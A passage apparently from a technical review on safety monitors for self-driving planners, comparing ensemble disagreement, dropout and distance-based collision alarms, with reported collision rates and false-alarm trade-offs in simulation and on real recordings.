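With the same five networks, an alarm based on their disagreement about the car's path worked poorly, and one based on the distance to other road users worked much better. The networks may disagree even when every plan is safe, for example by choosing different speeds on an empty road and so ending at different points. They may also agree on a path that hits a parked car.

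The lower bound on clearance is the mean predicted distance minus one standard deviation, the same rule a controller uses for a safety margin. Xiong and colleagues' result is weak evidence that the ensemble's error bar is useful, because they do not report the score for the mean distance alone and a single network that checked for overlaps did about as well. Most of the information probably came from the predicted positions, and little from the disagreement between the ensemble's networks.

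The test of dropout was also narrow. Xiong and colleagues used it in one layer of the planner, at a rate of 0.1 and with four passes. Ten passes raised the result only from 64% to 67%. In a simulator of dangerous situations, dropout was no better than guessing.

They used the same simulator to test whether an alarm can prevent collisions. When the alarm went off, the car braked to a stop. Over 1,000 runs per system, UniAD collided 63.9% of the time without an alarm, 33.3% with the overlap check and 23.7% with the best trained monitor. They did not let dropout or an ensemble trigger the brakes, so the results are evidence for collision alarms in general but do not show which uncertainty estimator is safest.

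Every run in the simulator was dangerous, so needless braking had no downside there. On ordinary recordings, the best monitor detected only 34% to 54% of dangerous episodes, depending on the planner, when the threshold allowed one false alarm every two minutes. It detected 71% to 84% when the threshold allowed one every 30 seconds, but a car that stopped that often would create risks for the traffic behind it.

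In 11% to 21% of the colliding plans on the real recordings, depending on the planner, the planner had not detected the other road user at all. An error bar on the distance cannot help here, because the controller has no distance to subtract it from.

No published experiment seems to have compared a deep ensemble, dropout and a single variance head in the same closed-loop controller with a distance predicted from images. Li and colleagues' cruise controllers predict such a distance but use only ensembles. The Husky comparison includes several estimators, but the robot has exact distances instead of predicting them from images.
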